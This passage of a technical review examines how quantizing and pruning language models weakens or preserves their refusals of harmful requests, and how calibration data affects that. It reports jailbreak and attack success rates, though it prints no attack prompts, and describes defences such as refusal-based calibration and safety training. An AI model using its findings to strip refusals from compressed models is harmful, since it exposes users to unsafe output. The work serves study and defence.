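The evidence is not enough to estimate how much of the loss in refusal comes from calibration text. Some refusals disappear even when quantization uses no calibration text, so the text can't be the only cause. At 4 bits, models lose similar amounts of refusal under AWQ and GPTQ, which suggests that the text isn't the main cause either. The text could plausibly have a larger effect with GPTQ at 3 bits. At that setting, the choice of text changed a reasoning model's accuracy by 37 points in one study, and Hong and colleagues saw a chat model's toxicity score collapse in another. Neither study tested how different kinds of text affect refusal.

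A direct experiment would quantize one chat model with GPTQ several times, at both 3 and 4 bits, changing only the calibration text. One calibration set would contain web pages, another would contain ordinary conversations in the model's chat format, and a third would replace some of those conversations with harmful requests and the original model's refusals. All three would have the same number of tokens, and each would need several random samples, because redrawing a sample can change safety scores. The data-free comparison would be plain rounding with the same bits and scales. None of the quantized models would be fine-tuned.

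A test of refusal would give the original model and every quantized version the same new harmful requests, with the same software, system prompt and sampling settings. About 500 requests would usually be enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points when the attack success rate is near 10%. The test should also include harmless questions that sound dangerous, to detect excessive refusal.

If GPTQ calibrated on web pages lost more refusals than plain rounding, its corrections would be harming refusal. If it lost fewer with ordinary conversations than with web pages, chat text would be helping, and a further improvement with the third set would show that including refusals helps too. The loss remaining with the best of the three sets would be an upper limit on the loss GPTQ cannot avoid at that precision.

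## Refusal after pruning

Quantization can weaken refusals even though it keeps every weight, whereas pruning deletes some of them. If the inputs that trigger a refusal are rarely active in the calibration text, a pruner could delete the weights that act on those inputs, just as Wanda deleted the larger weight in the two-weight example.

### Weights that matter for refusals

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether refusals depend on weights that would score as unimportant on general text. They scored the weights of two Llama 2 chat models once on harmful requests with the model's refusals and once on ordinary instructions with answers. The two rankings overlapped only partly, and they differed more in the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, than in the attention layers,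 which combine information from different tokens. About 3% of the weights mattered for refusals but much less for general tasks.

Refusal also needs ordinary language ability, since a model has to understand a request before it can decline it. Calibrating on web text should protect that ability. The 3% of weights specific to refusal are more at risk, because calibrating on web text does little to protect them, and pruning to 50% sparsity deletes enough weights that it could remove all of them.

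The claim that ordinary pruning does this is an inference. Wei and colleagues picked out weights for their role in refusals, whereas an ordinary pruner deletes the weights that score lowest on its calibration text. A weight that matters more for refusals than for general text can still rank in the top half on general text, so the pruner keeps it. Ordinary pruning also deletes weights that a model needs to write a harmful answer. The general text in their study was instructions, not web pages.

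### Changing only the calibration text

Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a more direct test. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of two chat models, once with refusals of harmful requests as the calibration text and once with ordinary instructions from a collection called Alpaca, after filtering out anything related to safety. They then sent each model 100 harmful requests, both plain and with added text designed to defeat refusals. The last column averages their five short tests of general ability:

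| Model | Pruning | Attack success, plain (%) | Attack success, added text (%) | Short tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | none | 16 | 9 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, refusals | 17 | 13 | 59.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Wanda, instructions | 17 | 24 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | magnitude | 60 | 35 | 53.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 1 | 1 | – |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, refusals | 1 | 4 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | Wanda, instructions | 4 | 13 | 61.7 |

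The calibration text made little difference to how often the pruned models refused plain requests. Even when the calibration instructions included nothing about safety, the pruned models refused almost as often as the originals. This is evidence that ordinary calibration text does not lead Wanda to delete most of what refusal depends on.

The calibration text mattered more when the requests included the added attack text. Pruning with instructions raised the attack success rate by 15 points on Llama 2 and 12 on Llama 3, while pruning with refusals raised it by 4 and 3. Using refusals therefore avoided about three quarters of the increase. The average difference between the two calibration texts, 10 points, is about three standard errors. When Chhabra and Khalili changed the sampling settings instead of adding attack text, pruning with refusals again gave lower attack success rates in all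 four comparisons, by 2 to 6 points.

Calibrating on refusals lowered scores on the short tests by 1.7 points for Llama 2 and 0.3 points for Llama 3. Those tests don't cover mathematics or coding, the skills that Wanda damages most.

The calibration refusals may suit this test unusually well because they respond to requests from AdvBench, which also supplied the test requests. Neither calibration text consisted of web pages like those in C4, so the size of the loss with C4 is unknown. But Wei and colleagues found a similar benefit. When they deleted the weights that mattered least on refusal text, the model became slightly more resistant to some attacks and mostly kept its general ability. Deleting 10% of the weights at random weakened both its resistance and its general ability.

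Magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text, raised Llama 2's attack success rate on plain requests from 16% to 60%. Wanda did far less harm with either text, so unsuitable calibration text was again much better than none.

Chhabra and Khalili attribute the lost refusals to a change in the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Their figures fit this explanation poorly. For both Llama 2 and Llama 3, the version calibrated on refusals was better at refusing than the version calibrated on instructions, even though its refusal direction had changed more. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, Llama 2's similarity to the original was 0.35 after calibration on refusals and 0.54 after calibration on instructions. For Llama 3, the figures were 0.73 and 0.90.

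### Light pruning without calibration text

Magnitude pruning at 50% sparsity damages almost everything, so its effect on refusal there says little about lighter pruning. In their October 2026 study, Li, Huang and colleagues removed the smallest 10% or 20% of the weights from the six models they had also quantized, and sent each version the same 100 harmful prompts. They emphasize the refusals that each model lost, but the same subtraction as for NF4 shows that pruning also added some:

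| Model | Lost, 10% sparsity | Gained, 10% sparsity | Lost, 20% sparsity | Gained, 20% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

No model refused less overall at 10% sparsity, but three did at 20%. Qwen had the largest net drop, losing seven refusals and gaining two, but chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 18% of the time. Across all six models at 20%, pruning removed 44 refusals and added 40.

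In counts by Li, Huang and colleagues, light pruning changes which requests a model refuses but hardly changes the total number of refusals. Losing even one refusal can be dangerous, but this is milder than the collapse they describe in the part of the model responsible for safety. Magnitude pruning uses no calibration text, so unsuitable text can't have caused any of these changes.

The number of refusals lost varies a good deal between models, and size explains only part of the variation. The smallest model lost the most refusals at 20% sparsity, but Gemma-2-2B lost fewer than any of the three larger models. The study doesn't report how many requests each model refused before pruning, so readers can't calculate what share of its refusals each one lost.

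Model families also differ widely in how often they give unsafe answers after pruning with SparseGPT. In *Debias-SparseGPT* (2026), 5.5% of the pruned Qwen-2.5-7B's answers to HarmBench requests were unsafe, compared with 26.5% for the pruned Llama-3.1-8B and 51.0% for the pruned Vicuna-1.5-7B. Models differ before pruning too, so these rates alone don't show how much SparseGPT weakened refusal.

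### Moderate pruning with Wanda

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that pruning can make a model harder to jailbreak. They wrote 225 harmful tasks, put each into ten jailbreak prompts, and sent all 2,250 combinations to three chat models with about 7 billion weights. They pruned only the attention layers, using Wanda at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity.

Llama 2 Chat, which refused most often to begin with, improved most. Its refusals rose by an average of 8.5% across five task categories and peaked at 20% sparsity, but at 30% sparsity it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, the least resistant of the three, hardly changed.

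Attention layers hold about a third of Llama 2's weights, so removing 20% of the attention weights deletes only about 6% of the model. When Hasan and colleagues pruned every layer, as Wanda normally does, the model was less resistant than when they pruned only the attention layers, so their best result doesn't describe ordinary use of the method.

Their other tests add little evidence. With AdvBench tasks in the same jailbreak prompts, Llama 2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 requests before pruning and 5,706 after 20% pruning, so there was almost no room to improve. They also tried an automated attack on ten requests. It succeeded four times on the original model and never after 30% pruning, a difference they report as significant (p = 0.03). Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives a p-value of about 0.09. After 40% pruning, the attack again succeeded four times.

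*Compressed but Compromised?* gives the main finding some support, reporting that pruning 10 to 30% of a model increases its resistance to jailbreaks and that heavier compression reduces it. Li, Huang and colleagues' results conflict with this less than their conclusions do, since their models gained slightly more refusals than they lost at 10% sparsity. They also used plain harmful requests, while Hasan and colleagues used elaborate jailbreaks. Chhabra and Khalili found weaker resistance to attacks at 50% sparsity, as expected well past the sparsity at which resistance peaks.

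### Whether weaker models comply less

A pruned model might refuse more often because it has become worse at understanding requests. Similarly, Xu, Gupta and colleagues found that heavily pruned models scored as harmless on toxicity tests because their output was unintelligible.

Most counts of refusals have the opposite bias. Li, Huang and colleagues, and Chhabra and Khalili, treat an answer as compliance if it lacks certain words or phrases, so gibberish usually counts as compliance. These studies may therefore overstate the harm from heavy pruning. Hasan and colleagues trained a language model to sort answers into refusals, correct answers and incomplete ones. They counted incomplete answers as successful jailbreaks, so incoherent output can't explain the gain they found.

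Llama 2 also kept most of its general ability at 20% sparsity, where refusals peaked. Its MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 47.5% and its GSM8K score from 19.7% to 18.2%. At 30% sparsity, its GSM8K score fell to 15.5% and it refused less often than at 20%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that reduced understanding did not cause the increase in refusals.

Pruned models may refuse more jailbreaks because they have become slightly worse at following elaborate instructions, a skill that none of the ability tests by Hasan and colleagues measures. Many jailbreaks work only if the model follows such instructions, for example by playing a character who has no rules. A model that ignores the character may refuse the harmful request, as it would if the request were made plainly. Hasan and colleagues prefer a different explanation, that pruning makes the model attend more to the harmful part of the prompt.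 In Llama 2, their measure of this attention also peaked at 20% sparsity, but a peak shared across a few sparsity levels is weak evidence of a cause.

In von Rad and colleagues' tests of instruction-following, removing half of Llama-3.1-8B's weights left it with 44% to 88% of its original IFBench score, depending on the pruning method and sparsity pattern. Three of their pruned versions of Llama also resisted jailbreaks better than the original. This would fit the explanation that pruned models fail to follow the jailbreak's instructions, but the three versions have identical jailbreak scores, which may be copying errors.

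Severe damage doesn't generally make a model refuse more. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between two and seven whole layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion weights. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their mathematics scores and at most 5% of their function-calling scores. They refused between 29% and 51% of unsafe requests, down from between 66% and 97% before pruning.

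Dhoka and colleagues did not judge whether the answers were harmful, so some of those lost refusals may have been replaced by useless text. Their balanced score alone would have hidden much of the change. It averages the rate of refusing unsafe requests with the rate of answering harmless ones, so a model that refuses nothing would still score 50%. The score kept 75% to 85% of its original value.

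The 126 calibration examples that Dhoka and colleagues used to choose which layers to remove already included some safety examples. A sixth of the set came from a pool of harmful and harmless requests, all answered by the original model. Including them did not prevent the loss. Removing whole layers allows far fewer choices than removing single weights, so this result doesn't contradict the benefit Chhabra and Khalili found with Wanda.

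Measuring separately how well a model predicts requests and how well it predicts answers can help distinguish refusal from incompetence. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) did this for a method that prunes a model to make it safer. The pruned model predicted harmful requests almost exactly as well as the original, which suggests that pruning had not impaired its comprehension of them. It gave less probability to the first word of an unsafe answer and more to typical refusals, and its refusal rate on one test rose from 55.7% to 93.2%. Hasan and colleagues compared predictions only for the prompts. Their pruned Llama 2 predicted the jailbreak wording less well than the original did, which could mean either that it was more sensitive to unusual prompts or that its comprehension of them was worse.

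## Choosing calibration data that covers more skills

Heavy pruning can almost eliminate a skill that the calibration text leaves out, as it did to coding when the text was C4. One remedy is to divide the calibration set among the skills the model should keep. If the set is fixed at 128 sequences, adding mathematics means removing some web text or code.

### An equal share for each skill

Xu and colleagues sorted their sources into four pools (general text, commonsense, code and mathematics) and drew 32 sequences from each to make a mixture they call Balanced. The table shows the percentage of its original scores that Llama-3.1-8B kept after SparseGPT pruned it to 60% sparsity. The last three rows are for calibration sets that the model wrote itself, using methods explained below.

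| Calibration set | General | Commonsense | Coding | Mathematics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 84.4 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath | 46.2 | 81.8 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
| Balanced | 59.7 | 85.3 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |
| Self-Cal | 57.2 | 84.0 | 26.4 | 19.0 | 46.7 |
| self-generated and filtered | 56.2 | 85.3 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 44.3 |
| IGSP | 56.1 | 85.5 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 57.1 |

The mixture preserves almost as much general ability as C4 and far more coding ability. However, it preserves 14 points less mathematical ability than MetaMath, the best single source, so it is a poor choice for a model that only needs to do mathematics. Coding accounts for 8.1 points of the mixture's 8.8-point lead over MetaMath in the total.

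The advantage shrinks quickly with lighter pruning:

| Sparsity (SparseGPT) | Lead over C4 (points) | Lead over MetaMath (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| 40% | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 17.2 | 4.1 |
| 60% | 18.8 | 8.8 |

At 60% sparsity, SparseGPT with the mixture also beat both sources on Qwen2.5-7B (74.0%, against 65.3% for MetaMath and 50.1% for C4) and on Llama-3.1-70B. The evidence for the mixture is weaker with Wanda. The mixture led C4 by only 3.8 points on the smaller Llama at 60% sparsity, and at 40% it preserved less performance than Wikipedia text alone.

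Some of the gain could come from calibration text that resembles the tests. The pools include training questions from GSM8K and MBPP, and test questions from those datasets supply half of the mathematics and coding scores. On Xu and colleagues' second group of tests, the mixture kept 64.4%, MetaMath 56.6% and C4 44.4%. The coding tests in that group, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, aren't independent, because they reuse the problems of HumanEval and MBPP with stricter checks. Without coding, the mixture kept 66.9%, MetaMath 65.5% and C4 56.9%. The mixture's lead over C4 therefore extends to new tests, but most of its lead over MetaMath again depends on coding.

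### How much text a skill needs

Xu and colleagues also left out one pool at a time, and tripled the weight of one pool at a time. In each case the other pools shared the remaining places equally. The following table shows how much of each skill the Llama model kept, depending on how many of the 128 sequences came from that skill's own pool:

| Sequences from the skill's own pool | General | Coding | Mathematics |
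|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46.9 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| 32 | 59.7 | 52.3 | 37.8 |
| 64 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 42.5 |

The first 32 sequences of code raise coding retention by 32 points, but the next 32 raise it by only 6. Using 64 sequences of mathematics instead of 32 raises mathematics retention by 5 points but lowers coding retention by 10 and general ability by 8.

The square root in Wanda's norm suggests why the first sequences of a given kind of text matter most. If an input is active only on mathematical text, a calibration set that is one-quarter mathematics gives it half the norm that an all-mathematics set would, and a set that is half mathematics gives it 71%. A similar rule probably holds for SparseGPT.

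Small departures from equal shares hardly matter. Two mixtures with shares within 15% of equal had totals of 57.3% and 57.7%. Xu and colleagues also report that "math-heavy" and "code-heavy" sets did worse, at 53.5% and 55.9%, and conclude that coverage matters more than weighting. But the configuration names give only three shares (4:3:3), and the code-heavy set kept 21.8% of mathematics, close to the 18.6% kept with no mathematics pool. Each set may therefore have left out a pool. If so, the comparison is good evidence that coverage matters but is little evidence about weighting.

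*Iterative Structured Pruning for Large Language Models with Multi-Domain Calibration* (2026) applies the same idea to structured pruning, calibrating on a mixture of ordinary language, code and mathematics.

### Text the model writes itself

A developer may have no suitable collection of text for each skill, and few companies publish the data they trained a model on. Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024), in *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, proposed using text from the model itself, on the theory that its own writing resembles what it learned from. Their method, Self-Cal, needs no other input:

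1. Give the model only the special token that marks the start of a text.
2. Draw each next token at random according to the model's predicted probabilities, until it ends the text.
3. Join texts until they fill 2,048 tokens, and repeat until there are 128 sequences.

There is no selection step. For models trained on several languages, Williams and colleagues used a common English word as the first word because all their tests were in English.

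One comparison of calibration sources used ten short tests, with 2:4 pruning and 4-bit quantization. On Llama-3.1-8B pruned with SparseGPT, Self-Cal scored 53.8%, between WikiText (52.6%) and C4 (54.8%). On Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, Self-Cal beat C4 by 2.1 points. Much of Phi-2's training data came from another language model, so web pages may represent it badly. Quantization produced smaller gains and sometimes losses. Mistral 7B quantized with GPTQ scored 0.9 points lower with Self-Cal than with C4.

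Ji, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Calibration Data for Pruning Large Language Models*, first tested the theory behind this approach on DCLM-7B, whose training data is public. They pruned the model in the 2:4 pattern. With Wanda, it averaged 62.9% on seven short tests when calibrated on a sample of its own training data, 62.5% with C4, 62.3% with the mixed collection SlimPajama and 61.0% with Wikipedia. Sources that shared more three-word sequences with the training data gave higher averages. Increasing the sample from 64 to 2,048 sequences changed the averages by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, so using more text did not make up for a poor source.

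Their own method keeps the first few tokens of each existing document (one to four worked best) and has the model generate the rest. It then calculates the perplexity of each generated text under the same model, discards the 20% with the highest perplexity, and takes the calibration set from what remains. With Wanda at 60% sparsity, this raised the average from 62.1% to 64.7% when the openings came from Wikipedia, and from 63.9% to 64.8% when they came from C4. The filter contributed little, since the Wikipedia version scored 64.5% without it.

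These tests did not include programming or long mathematical solutions. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Self-Cal beat C4 by 6.7 points in total, almost entirely because it kept 26% of coding ability. Models that generate text freely may produce enough code to preserve some of that ability. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) reported that its model often generated programs, and described this as a possible drawback because the tests were in English prose.

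The filtered version did slightly worse than Self-Cal, but that comparison may not be a fair test of Ji and colleagues' method. Xu and colleagues describe a filter that uses vocabulary entropy and a target distribution of perplexity, whereas the original method only discards the least predictable texts.

Another weakness of free generation is that how much of each skill the set contains depends on the model's habits. Williams and colleagues found that Llama's own text had fewer distinct phrases than C4 or WikiText. For reasoning models, *Think Before You Prune* (2025) partly avoids this by having the model solve problems and calibrating on its reasoning.

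### Skill pools with two filters

Xu and colleagues' second method, IGSP (Information-Guided Self-Calibration for Pruning), asks the model for each skill separately. Its inputs are the model, a list of skills, a prompt for each one and an allowed range of perplexity. Mathematics works like this:

1. Prompt the model to write many grade-school word problems with solutions.
2. Keep those whose perplexity under the unpruned model lies between 2 and 4, the range found in GSM8K and MetaMath.
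3. Pick the texts one at a time, each time taking the one that adds the most new four-word sequences, until there are 32.

The same steps apply to the other skills, with ranges of 2 to 4.5 for code, 4 to 8 for commonsense and 5 to 12 for general text. Both filters are based on the correlations that Xu and colleagues found across their 15 sources.

With SparseGPT at 60% sparsity, IGSP came within 1.7 points of the Balanced mixture on Llama-3.1-8B and beat it by 1.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. Removing parts of the method on Llama shows where the gain comes from:

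| Version | Total at 50% sparsity | Total at 60% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Cal, for comparison | 66.8 | 46.7 |
| IGSP without separate skills | 66.2 | 44.8 |
| skill pools only, random choice | 71.5 | 49.2 |
| IGSP without perplexity ranges | 69.9 | 50.4 |
| IGSP without the repetition limit | 72.1 | 51.5 |
| full IGSP | 75.3 | 57.1 |

Without the skill pools, the filters did no better than Self-Cal. With the pools, each filter alone adds at most 2.3 points at 60% sparsity, but the two together add 7.9. At 50% sparsity, choosing text for its new phrases without a perplexity range was worse than choosing at random, possibly because garbled text contains many new phrases and the perplexity range keeps it out.

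The results on Qwen raise doubts about how much the exact ranges matter. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the ranges for that model, the one for general text ran from 4.9 to 474, which excludes very little, yet IGSP still beat the mixture of real text.

Although the model writes all of IGSP's calibration text, the method still depends partly on outside data. Its perplexity ranges come from published collections, and its mathematics prompt describes the kind of problem found in GSM8K.

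### Selecting by activations

He et al. choose calibration text based on its effects inside the model. Their method, COLA, takes existing datasets and a weight for each skill as input, and has three stages.

The first stage picks datasets to maximize Σ w_c × coverage(S, c), where w_c is the weight of skill c and coverage measures how well the datasets S represent it. The published coverage formula adds a similarity score and a KL divergence. The plus sign is probably a mistake, because KL divergence is larger when two texts differ more, so adding it raises the coverage score for a mismatch. The second stage cuts the text to a suitable length and, where possible, turns it into questions and answers with explicit reasoning.

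The third stage selects individual samples. COLA runs each candidate through the uncompressed model, summarizes the activations in every layer, and reduces the summary to 64 numbers by random projection. It then uses k-means to sort the candidates into 128 groups with similar activations and keeps the candidate nearest the centre of each group.

COLA picks from each group of candidates, so unusual text is more likely to be selected than it would be at random. Suppose that ten of 10,000 candidates are programs and the rest are web pages. A random sample of 128 would include a program only about 12% of the time. If the programs form their own group, COLA always picks one.

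The measured gains are small. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pruned to 50% with SparseGPT, COLA scored as follows, in per cent:

| Calibration text | Commonsense | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| uncompressed model | 65.6 | 39.0 | 43.0 |
| C4, random sample | 42.7 | 19.6 | 15.9 |
| self-generated and filtered | 43.6 | 19.9 | 15.9 |
| COLA | 44.2 | 20.1 | 16.1 |

Compared with C4, COLA recovered 7% of the loss in commonsense, 2% in mathematics and 1% in coding. It did better when the target was a single skill. Using it to select samples from MathQA raised the mathematics score from 23.6% to 25.1%. Choosing the right subject helped more, since switching from WikiText to MathQA had already added 4.4 points.

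### Skills nobody lists

All of these methods except free generation require someone to name the skills in advance. When Xu et al. left the code pool out of their mixture, coding retention fell from 52% to 20%, and a skill that never had a pool could suffer similarly. Their tests were entirely in English and did not cover safety, so a set balanced across four skills may still work poorly for Lithuanian or for refusing harmful requests. He et al. recommend including each language in proportion to its expected use, but they compared COLA with other sets only on perplexity, commonsense, mathematics and coding.

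Choosing text that looks good to a person doesn't replace listing the skills the text should cover. Wikipedia was the most carefully edited of Ji and colleagues' four sources and gave the worst results. Calibrating on any text is usually better than using none, but on DCLM-7B at 60% sparsity, Wanda with Wikipedia or SlimPajama did worse than magnitude pruning, which uses no calibration text. *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?* (2024) found C4 reliable across nine tasks but not the best source.

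Nonsense text isn't dependable calibration data either. Ai and colleagues got better results from a jumble of fantasy names than from a passage about the Crusades, but a rambling passage about fruit trees and concrete chairs led to a WikiText perplexity of 534, against 105 for the names. Williams and colleagues found that random tokens were the worst calibration source for nearly every model and method they tested.

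A safer approach is to judge a calibration set by its results, as Ai and colleagues did when choosing among random batches of passages. They ranked 20 candidate sets using three different reference samples, and the top four were the same each time. This makes the choice depend less on luck, but the reference text has to include every skill that matters, which still requires a list of those skills.

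### An illustration with 128 sequences

Suppose a developer wants to prune a multilingual assistant to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT. It has to answer questions, hold conversations, write programs and solve mathematics problems for users of English, Spanish, Arabic and Lithuanian. The following allocation is an illustration, and no study has tested it:

| Sequences of 2,048 tokens | English | Spanish | Arabic | Lithuanian | Total |
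|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| general text | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| everyday questions and conversation | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| code with explanations | 26 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 32 |
| worked mathematics | 17 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 32 |
| total | 59 | 23 | 23 | 23 | 128 |

The rows follow the Balanced mixture. The code sequences are mostly in English because programming languages use English keywords, and the few non-English sequences contain explanations in the user's language. The mathematics sequences are spread more evenly across languages because solving a word problem requires understanding the question.

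The columns depart from He and colleagues' advice to match calibration data to expected use. If 5% of requests were in Lithuanian, proportional shares would give it about 6 sequences. By the square-root rule, an input active only in Lithuanian would then have 22% of the norm it would get from an all-Lithuanian set, compared with 42% from 23 sequences. The extra sequences go where the risk seems greatest, because languages with little training data tend to lose most. Chimoto and colleagues also got their best GPTQ perplexity by calibrating on equal shares of ten languages.

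The developer could probably use fewer Spanish examples. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* reports that English calibration text worked well in seven widely used languages until the pruning became heavy. The developer would also have to remove examples from these rows to make room for harmful requests and refusals.

To check the allocation, the developer could prune separate copies of the model using this set, C4 and an English-only version of the same four rows, with several random samples of each. The tests should cover each skill in each language and use questions from collections that supplied none of the calibration text. If the model did badly at Lithuanian mathematics but still did well at Lithuanian conversation and English mathematics, the developer would first add to the five Lithuanian mathematics sequences.

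## Keeping refusal through compression

### Refusals in the calibration set

The simplest way to protect refusal would be to put harmful requests and the original model's refusals into the calibration set. Chhabra and Khalili tried this when pruning with Wanda, and it prevented about three quarters of the rise in attack success under added attack text. The evidence is less direct for quantization, because Wee and colleagues leave the effect of different calibration sets on safety to future work. The closest experiment, in the Q-realign work discussed below, used harmful requests with a special objective.

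Under the layer-wise objective, including refusals in the calibration set should help, but how much depends on how long the refusal signal stays active. Suppose 13 of the 128 sequences hold about 130 short conversations in which the model refuses. If the inputs that trigger refusal are active throughout those conversations, they are active on 10% of all tokens, and Wanda gives them 32% of the norm of an equally strong input that is always active. If they are active only on the first token of each answer, Wanda gives them 2% of that norm.

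The objective also measures only how closely the compressed model matches the original. If earlier fine-tuning has weakened the original model's refusals, adding harmful requests to the calibration set would at best preserve the weakened behaviour.

### Training before compression

Liu and colleagues, who found that 4-bit rounding weakened refusal more than random noise did, tried to make refusal withstand small changes to the weights. They first gave a model 100 steps of ordinary safety training on 800 examples. They then took ten steps of another kind, which measure the safety loss f after moving the weights θ slightly in a random direction v and in the opposite direction. The estimated slope is

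g = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v,

where β sets the size of the move. Steps based on this estimate lower the average loss around the current weights, so a small rounding error should do less harm. Liu and colleagues applied them only to the layers where noise or quantization raised the safety loss most.

The HarmBench classifier gave these attack success rates:

| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16-bit (%) | 4-bit weights (%) | 4-bit weights and activations (%) |
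|---|---|---|---|
| original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| after ordinary safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 14.7 |
| after the ten extra steps | 7.0 | 9.0 | 12.3 |

Ordinary safety training produced most of the improvement, cutting the increase caused by 4-bit weights from 10.3 points to 2.3. It also lowered the 4-bit model's average on 11 short tests from 65.3% to 62.7%, and the extra steps lowered it by about another half point.

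The benefit of the extra steps is hard to separate from chance. When Liu and colleagues used Wanda scores to choose the layers instead, attack success was still 7.0% at 16 bits but rose to 13.7% with 4-bit weights. They conclude that pruning scores miss the layers where refusal is fragile. But applying the steps to every layer gave an attack success of 6.7%, better than their selection. Tiny changes before rounding may shift the result by a few points in either direction. The steps did make a larger difference with 4-bit weights and activations, where attack success as judged by the Llama Guard 3 classifier fell from 25.0% to 17.7%.

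On Qwen2-7B-Instruct, rounding the weights to 4 bits did not weaken refusal. Also rounding the activations made the model unusable, with a perplexity above 3,000. Attack success was then 0% by the HarmBench classifier and 100% by a search for refusal phrases, so neither number measures safety.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, try to spread refusal over more of the network. They look for neurons whose activations differ most between harmful requests and similarly worded harmless ones. While training the model to prefer safe answers over harmful ones, they switch these neurons off in stages, starting with those that differ most, so the remaining neurons have to produce the refusals. At the end they switch the original neurons back on.

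They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion weights by deliberately removing the neurons most involved in refusal. A judge scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 (refusal or useless) to 1 (fully harmful). With the new training, the worst-case average fell from 0.81 to 0.11 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.74 to 0.33 on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. On Gemma-2-2B, ordinary preference training alone lowered it from 0.71 to 0.52, and switching off the neurons during training lowered it to 0.23. Changes in MMLU scores ranged from −3.2 to +0.7 points across the four models.

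Dashtbani and Dmitrienko also measured needless refusal, using 100 harmless questions that sound dangerous. The models refused 2% to 5% of them before the training and 1% to 4% afterwards. The training data included 150 other questions from the same collection, which made the test easier. The measurement was still useful, because Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused 48% of the harmless questions under an earlier defence, Deep Refusal, which also resisted the removal of neurons fairly well.

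None of these experiments involved ordinary compression. Spreading refusal across more weights could plausibly help it survive pruning, which would have to delete more of them to remove it. The case is weaker for quantization, because rounding changes nearly every weight.

### A contrastive loss during quantization

Wee and colleagues change what the quantizer tries to achieve. Their contrastive alignment loss compares the quantized model's predictions with those of two 16-bit models: the chat model and the base model from which developers made it. The loss is

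L = KL(p_chat ‖ p_q) − α × KL(p_base ‖ p_q),

where p_q is the quantized model's prediction and KL is the KL divergence between two predictions. The first term pulls the quantized model towards the chat model and covers the 500 tokens the chat model considers most likely. The second term pushes it away from the base model and covers the 500 tokens on which the chat and base models differ most. In each case the method rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Wee and colleagues set α to 0.75.

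The method needs the base model and 128 samples of WikiText, but no safety data. It uses the loss to adjust scalings and rotations that make the weights and activations easier to round, and GPTQ then does the rounding.

A simplified example shows how the push changes the result. Suppose there are only two possible next tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a harmful answer. The chat model gives the refusal a probability of 0.9, and the base model gives it 0.2.

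| Quantized model's probability of refusing | Pull alone | Full loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.12 | −0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0 | −1.02 |
| 0.97 | 0.05 | −1.68 |

A drop from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the full loss by 0.74, about six times as much as it raises the pull alone. But the full loss keeps falling even after the quantized model becomes more certain to refuse than the chat model. This also happens at α = 1, which contradicts a claim in Wee and colleagues' appendix that an exact match gives the lowest loss. In practice, the limited adjustments and the WikiText samples restrain this overshoot. It could still make a model refuse harmless requests, and Wee and colleagues don't report testing for that.

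The gains on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge, are modest. With 4-bit weights and activations, using the loss raised scores over the strongest existing method by 2.6 points on Llama-3.1-8B, 0.8 on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. Wee and colleagues report attack success only in a chart for Qwen2-7B, in which their method did best. They also chose α by comparing SafetyBench scores on Llama-3.1-8B, so the 2.6-point gain is probably somewhat inflated. The chosen value scored 60.1%, compared with 58.1% for a value of 0.5 and 59.0% for a value of 1.

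The average on 11 ordinary tests rose by 0.2 points on Llama-3.1-8B and fell by 1.1 on Llama-2-7B and 0.6 on Qwen2-7B.

### Restoring refusals lost in fine-tuning

*Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model that has already stopped refusing many harmful requests. For example, a company might fine-tune a chat model on its own data, find that it now answers such requests, and want to repair it while quantizing it for release.

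The repair begins with the chat model as it was before fine-tuning. For each layer, Tan and colleagues fit a linear boundary, w·h + b = 0, that separates the layer's activations h on harmful requests from those on harmless ones. They then quantize the fine-tuned model with OmniQuant, which learns how to scale activations and clip weights, and use a different objective for each kind of calibration text:

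- on harmless text, the usual squared difference between the old and new outputs
- on harmful requests, λ log(1 + exp(−(w·ĥ + b))), where ĥ is the quantized model's activation and λ is a constant.

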